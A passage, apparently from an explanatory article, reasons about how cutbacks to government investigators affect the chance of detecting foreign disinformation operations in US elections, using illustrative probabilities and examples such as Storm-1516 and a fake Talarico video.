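Suppose *p* is 50%. If investigators had an 80% chance of catching an operation, finding nothing lowers the probability that there was one to about 17%. If cutbacks reduced their chance of catching it to 30%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 41%. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured how much the closures in Washington reduced the chance of detection.

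The reduction probably varies by type of operation. A fake that reaches a million people is hard to hide, and researchers outside government identified the Talarico video within about three days, so they are unlikely to have missed many operations of that size on X. Proving who ordered a fake is harder for them than finding it, because evidence such as payments and private messages usually comes from governments. The cutbacks may therefore have reduced what the public knows about who ordered the fakes more than what it knows about the fakes themselves.

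Small operations are much easier to miss. A false story in a race for county sheriff might reach 3,000 people in a local Facebook group that no researcher follows. Investigators also find familiar operators first, as they did when they identified Storm-1516 from three known accounts. A new network whose accounts all write differently would have no known accounts and no shared hashtag to search for. Haugen's remark about tweaking describes this kind of operation, so the lack of midterm examples is weaker evidence against her claim than against the possibility that a foreign government reached tens of millions of voters unnoticed.
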